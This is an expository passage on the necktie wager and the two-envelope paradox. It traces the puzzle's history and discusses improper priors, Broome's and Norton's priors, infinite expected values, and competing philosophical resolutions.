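The expected gain against a rival who carries *y* in this range is *b*(*y* − 1)/(*b* − 1), which averages zero for any rival with a mean of 1. A rival who sometimes carries less than 1/*b* does worse. He is already certain to win with 1/*b*, so carrying less gains him nothing, and he has to carry more at other times to keep his mean at 1.

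Suppose the mean is 1 dollar and the limit is 4. The density is then ⅓ × *y*^(−3/2) between 25 cents and 4 dollars, and *F*(*y*) = ⅔ × (2 − 1/√*y*). The player carries less than 1 dollar two thirds of the time, with an average of 50 cents in those cases and 2 dollars in the rest. Half the time he has less than 64 cents. Against a rival who always carries 1 dollar, he wins 1 dollar two thirds of the time and loses an average of 2 dollars one third of the time, so he breaks even. Against a rival who carries nothing half the time and 2 dollars the other half, he loses an average of 1 dollar when the rival has nothing and gains an average of 4/3 dollars when the rival has 2, for an overall gain of ½ × 4/3 − ½ × 1, or about 17 cents per game.

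The player usually carries little because a small sum is likely to win, and he loses little if it doesn't. But he has to average 1 dollar, so he carries a lot in a few games, which lets him carry little in the rest. He can't take this to the extreme of carrying 25 cents four fifths of the time and 4 dollars one fifth. A rival could undercut both sums by carrying 24 cents about 80% of the time and 3.99 dollars about 20%, and would win about 31 cents per game from him. Spreading his money over the whole range leaves no particular sum for a rival to undercut.

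The limited game also qualifies the claim that the unlimited one has no value. Suppose a player uses Ferguson's strategy for a limit of *b* against a rival who has no limit. If the rival carries *y*, the player's expected gain is at least *y* − 1 − 1/*b*. Since the rival's mean is 1, the player loses at most 1/*b* on average, which is one cent per game if *b* is 100 dollars. He can make this maximum as small as he likes by choosing a larger *b*, but he can never guarantee that he will avoid an average loss altogether. Many game theorists define a game's value as the result that players can get as close as they like to guaranteeing, and by that definition the unlimited game has a value of zero. Pradham more safely describes Carroll and colleagues' result as showing that there is no optimal strategy.

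## From neckties to two envelopes

In the two-envelope problem, one sealed envelope holds twice as much money as the other. A player picks one at random and may then swap it for the other before opening either. He calls the amount in his envelope *a*, so the other holds either 2*a* or *a*/2. Because he picked at random, he gives each possibility a chance of one half. The expected value of the other envelope is then

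½ × 2*a* + ½ × *a*/2 = 5*a*/4,

and he seems to gain *a*/4 on average by swapping. But he could have said the same if he had picked the other envelope, and once he has swapped, the same calculation tells him to swap back.

### How the ties became envelopes

The next version of the puzzle after Kraitchik's appeared in *A Mathematician's Miscellany* (1953) by the English mathematician J. E. Littlewood, who credited it to the physicist Erwin Schrödinger. As Nalebuff describes it, an infinite pack contains cards with a number on each side. One card has 0 and 1, ten have 1 and 2, a hundred have 2 and 3, and so on. Someone draws a card at random and holds it between two players, and whoever sees the higher number wins. A player who sees a 2 knows that the card is one of the ten with 1 and 2 or the hundred with 2 and 3, so he has only one chance in eleven of winning and would rather have the other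 side. Whatever numbers they see, both players would rather swap sides. But nobody could draw at random from such a pack, because every number would have a chance of zero, and Littlewood himself called the setup a "monstrous hypothesis".

Gardner published a version with wallets in the early 1980s, and Sandy Zabell published the envelope version in 1988 as the "exchange paradox". According to Gill, Zabell had heard the problem from Steve Budrys of the Odesta corporation. Zabell passed it on to Hal Varian, who told Nalebuff, and Nalebuff put it in his puzzle column in 1988. Lawrence Waldman, a reader of the column, then sent him Kraitchik's description of the neckties, which Nalebuff printed in 1989.

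In Nalebuff's main version, a coin decides whether Baba gets double or half of what Ali has. Ali's 5/4 calculation is correct, because Baba's envelope is equally likely to hold double or half of hers whatever hers holds, but Baba's calculation is wrong. In the now standard version, somebody fills both envelopes before the player picks one, and the player is in Baba's position whichever he picks.

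### A swap at double stakes

Suppose two men play the necktie wager with envelopes that hold *X* and 2*X*. If they swapped envelopes, one would gain *X* and the other would lose *X*. In the wager, the man with 2*X* hands over all of it, so the gain and loss are both 2*X*, and the wager is equivalent to the swap with the stakes doubled.

The mistaken expected gains differ by the same factor:

| | Other envelope holds 2*a* | Other envelope holds *a*/2 | Average with equal chances |
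|---|---|---|---|
| **Swap** | +*a* | −*a*/2 | +*a*/4 |
| **Wager** | +2*a* | −*a* | +*a*/2 |

The logician Raymond Smullyan restated the puzzle without probabilities in 1992. If a player's envelope holds *a*, he will gain *a* or lose *a*/2 by swapping, so his possible gain is greater than his possible loss. But if the two envelopes hold *X* and 2*X*, he will gain *X* or lose *X*, so his possible gain and loss are equal. Gill's short answer is that "possible gain" and "possible loss" mean different things in the two arguments.

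The original necktie puzzle differs from the envelope problem in two ways. First, it fixes no ratio between the amounts, so the bettor can say only that he would win more than he would lose, and cannot calculate a figure such as *a*/2. Second, the loser of the wager hands over the whole of the larger amount, whereas a swap transfers only the difference. The larger amount is twice the difference exactly when one envelope holds double the other. With purses of 9 and 10 pennies, a swap transfers one penny and the wager transfers ten.

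Without a fixed ratio between the two amounts, a player can expect to gain from the wager even when he would expect to lose by swapping. In the penny game with purses of 1 to 10 pennies, a man with six expects to gain 0.4 pennies from the wager. If he swapped purses instead, he would expect to lose half a penny, since the other purse contains 5.5 pennies on average.

### Equal chances at every amount

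By Gill's theorem, the player's chances cannot be equal at every amount. The envelopes show what it would take to make them equal.

Suppose that all the amounts are powers of 2. A player with 8 dollars has either the larger amount in the pair (4, 8) or the smaller amount in the pair (8, 16). These two cases are equally likely only if the pairs are equally likely. For a player with 16 dollars, the pairs (8, 16) and (16, 32) must be equally likely, and so on upwards and downwards without end. There are then infinitely many equally likely pairs, and their probabilities cannot add up to 1, because the sum is zero if each probability is zero and infinite if each has the same positive value.

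A person's prior is the set of probabilities he gives to the possible amounts before looking. Equal weights on every power of 2 cannot be scaled to add up to 1, so they are called an improper prior. If the amounts need not be powers of 2, the natural choice is to give equal weight to the ranges from 1 to 2 dollars, 2 to 4, 4 to 8, and so on. This spreads the weight evenly over the logarithm of the amount, with a density proportional to 1/*x*.

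Nalebuff writes instead that every amount would have to be equally likely, a mistake that Gill finds in several well-known writers. Chalmers (1994), in *The Two-Envelope Paradox*, gives a counterexample in which the smaller sum is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000 dollars. A player who finds about 100 dollars is twice as likely to have the smaller sum as the larger. His amount falls in a particular one-dollar range near 100 if he has the smaller sum and it is in that range, or if he has the larger sum and the smaller is in a 50-cent range near 50. The two chances would be equal only if the probability density were twice as high at 50 as at 100.

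A person might arrive at this prior by trying to assume nothing. Gill points out that someone who knows nothing about a sum of money also knows nothing about any multiple of it. That person's prior should then stay the same when every amount is multiplied by the same number, and only a density proportional to 1/*x* has that property.

A proper prior can make the 5/4 calculation correct for most amounts. If the smaller sum is equally likely to be any of the ten powers of 2 from 1 to 512, the calculation is correct at every possible amount from 2 to 512. A player with 1 dollar is sure to gain by swapping. A player with 1,024 dollars, which happens one time in 20, loses 512 by swapping, and on average this cancels the gains at all the other amounts.

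### A proper prior that brings the paradox back

The player does not need equal chances for swapping to be favourable. He gains *a* if the other envelope holds more and loses only *a*/2 if it holds less, so a chance of gaining above one third is enough. Broome (1995) showed in *The two-envelope paradox* that a proper prior can keep the chance above one third for every value of *a*.

In his best-known example, the smaller sum is 2ⁿ dollars with probability 2ⁿ/3ⁿ⁺¹, where *n* is 0, 1, 2 and so on. The probabilities are 1/3, 2/9, 4/27 and so on, each two thirds of the one before, and they add up to 1. Suppose that a player finds *a* dollars, where *a* is more than 1. The pair in which *a* is the smaller sum is two thirds as likely as the pair in which it is the larger. The other envelope therefore holds 2*a* with a chance of 2/5 and *a*/2 with a chance of 3/5. (Gill reverses these chances in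 one sentence, though the average he gives is right.) The expected gains are

- for the swap, 2/5 × *a* − 3/5 × *a*/2 = *a*/10
- for the wager, 2/5 × 2*a* − 3/5 × *a* = *a*/5.

A player who finds 1 dollar is sure to gain 1 dollar by swapping or 2 by betting. Both offers are therefore favourable whatever he finds, and the other player can reason the same way, this time using the correct chances.

The ratio need not be two thirds. Norton (1998), in *When the Sum of Our Expectations Fails Us*, lets each probability be *k* times the one before and finds that swapping has a positive expected gain for any *k* between ½ and 1. The gain is *a*(2*k* − 1)/(2(1 + *k*)), which approaches the original *a*/4 as *k* approaches 1 and the prior becomes improper. Nalebuff had already tried *k* = 1/√2 (about 0.71) and calculated that the players would be indifferent, but Norton could not reproduce his figures,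 and the formula gives an expected gain of about 12% of *a*.

All these priors have an infinite mean, even though their probabilities add up to 1. In Broome's example, each step doubles the sum but reduces its probability by only a third, so the contributions to the expected value keep growing: 1/3, 4/9, 16/27 and so on.

No prior with a finite mean could have the same effect. Ackermans proves that swapping is favourable at every amount only if each possible value of the smaller sum is more than half as likely as the value half its size. Doubling the sum then always outweighs the fall in its probability, so the contributions to the mean never shrink. The wager's gains and losses are twice those of the swap, so it also requires an infinite mean. An infinite mean is still necessary when the ratio between the two sums isn't fixed, because with a finite mean the player's conditional expectations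 would average zero, so they couldn't all be positive.

### Two wallets with infinite means

The wallet game shows this without any fixed ratio. Suppose that two men independently put *x* dollars in their wallets, where *x* is at least 1 and has density ½*x*^(−3/2). Ferguson's strategy has the same power of *x*, but here there is no upper limit. The chance that a wallet holds more than *a* dollars is 1/√*a*, so one wallet in ten holds more than 100 dollars.

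A man with *a* dollars loses them if the other man has less, which costs him *a*(1 − 1/√*a*), or *a* − √*a*, on average. His average winnings are

∫ *x* × ½*x*^(−3/2) d*x* = ∫ ½*x*^(−1/2) d*x*, taken from *a* to infinity.

The integral up to a limit *M* is √*M* − √*a*, which grows without bound as *M* increases. The man's expected gain is therefore infinite, however much he holds. If he has 100 dollars, his expected loss is 90 dollars and his expected winnings are infinite.

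The economist Steven Landsburg has described a reversed game, in which the man with the larger amount takes the other's money. With the same wallets, a man with *a* dollars now wins every amount between 1 and *a*, which is worth √*a* − 1 to him on average. He loses his own *a* dollars with a chance of 1/√*a*, which costs him √*a*. His expected result is

(√*a* − 1) − √*a* = −1.

He expects to lose exactly 1 dollar, whatever he holds. If he holds 100 dollars, for example, he wins 9 on average and loses 10. The other man expects to lose the same amount, although the game is zero-sum.

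A limit on the wallets removes the contradiction. Suppose the density has the same shape but no wallet can hold more than a million dollars. A man with less than 1,000 dollars still expects to lose, by up to 1 dollar. A man with more than 1,000 dollars expects to gain, by up to 1,000 dollars if he has the full million. Only about 3% of men have more than 1,000 dollars, but their expected gains balance all the expected losses. Raising the limit makes the men who expect to gain rarer and their gains larger, and with no limit every man expects to lose.

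### What do infinite means show?

Chalmers at first thought that infinite expected values resolved the paradox. If both envelopes have an infinite expected value, each expected value can be 1.12 times the other without contradiction, which he called an example of "the strange behavior of infinity". He later decided that he had explained the numbers but not what the player should do.

Clark and Shackel, in *The Two-envelope Paradox*, object that two options can both have infinite means while one is clearly better. In their example, someone fills envelope A first, then puts half or double that amount in envelope B, with the probabilities that the original prior gives for that amount. They hold that swapping A for B is always rational here, though not in the original problem. But every pair of amounts has the same probability in both cases, so a player has no reason to treat them differently.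 A simpler example supports their general point better. If one envelope always holds 1 dollar more than another, it is the better choice, even if both have infinite means.

Clark and Shackel also discuss a prior, which they credit to Robert Black, that keeps the average gain finite. The smaller sum is 1 with probability 1/6, and each later value 2ⁿ has probability (¼)ⁿ plus half the probability of the value before it. Swapping is favourable whatever amount the player finds in his envelope, and his expected gain is 7/12 when averaged over those amounts. It is −7/12 when averaged over the amounts in the other envelope, and zero when averaged over the possible totals. Clark and Shackel choose zero, because only averaging over the totals pairs every gain with an equal and equally likely loss.

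Norton had argued that there is no correct answer to choose. For Broome's prior, the possible gains and losses from swapping, each multiplied by its probability, are

1/6 − 1/6 + 2/9 − 2/9 + 8/27 − 8/27 + …

Grouping the terms by the pair of amounts gives (1/6 − 1/6) + (2/9 − 2/9) + …, which seems to be zero. Grouping them by the amount in the player's own envelope gives 1/6 + (−1/6 + 2/9) + (−2/9 + 8/27) + …, in which every group is positive. Grouping them by the amount in the other envelope makes every group negative. But the terms keep growing, so the series has no sum, and the expected gain from swapping an unopened envelope is undefined.

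Norton still accepts the calculation for any particular amount. A player who finds 16 dollars gains 1.60 on average by swapping. Over all games, however, the average gain never settles on a fixed value, because an occasional enormous win or loss outweighs all the earlier results. Clark and Shackel conclude that a player who looks in his envelope should ignore the amount he finds. That seems wrong for a single swap at 16 dollars, where he has a 2/5 chance of gaining 16 and a 3/5 chance of losing 8.

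Chalmers (2002), in *The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox*, moves closer to Norton's position. He imagines filling each envelope separately by tossing a coin until it lands heads, and putting in 2ⁿ dollars if the first heads comes on toss *n*. Each envelope's expected value is infinite, so whatever amount the player finds in one, he would rather have the other. It doesn't follow that he should swap before looking. Chalmers concludes that an option can be better given every possible amount without being better overall. He thinks it is safe to infer the second from the first when the expected values are finite, and leaves open how far the inference can be trusted beyond that.

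Ackermans agrees, and objects to Clark and Shackel's choice among three averages because "there are zero ways to calculate an undefined quantity". Their 7/12 is what the player now expects his expected gain to be once he has looked, not the expected gain of swapping now. Ackermans finds a plain mathematical error only in the version that concludes that B's mean is greater than A's, since both are infinite. The other versions depend on plausible rules for making decisions. One is never to choose an option if you are certain that you will later have good reason to wish you had chosen the other. A player who keeps his envelope and then opens it is certain to wish that he had swapped. Ackermans takes this as a reason to doubt the rule rather than to swap.

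Infinite means are also a problem for rules like Schwitzgebel and Dever's, which require a letter to have the same average in every case. Ackermans points out that the average amount in the player's envelope can be infinite whether that envelope holds the larger or the smaller amount, so the letter standing for it passes the test. The rule must also require the averages to be finite.

Gill thinks it is a mistake to focus on infinity. Economists often avoid the paradox by assuming a limit to how much any amount of money can be worth to a person, but he considers this too easy, because distributions with infinite means are useful models in fields such as finance and climatology. He thinks the real problem is that an expected value can be far larger than any average a player will ever see, which can happen even when everything is finite.

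Broome's prior illustrates his point if the smaller sum is capped at 2⁵⁰ dollars, with all the remaining probability placed on that sum. The mean of the smaller sum is then about 3.5 million dollars, although it is only 1 or 2 dollars in more than half of all games. Swapping is favourable at every amount except the highest, 2⁵¹ dollars, which a player finds about once in 1.3 billion games. A player who swaps at every amount except that one gains about 883,000 dollars per game on average. But in a million games he will almost certainly never find it, so he will do exactly as well as a player who always swaps. That player is as likely to lose any given sum as to win it.
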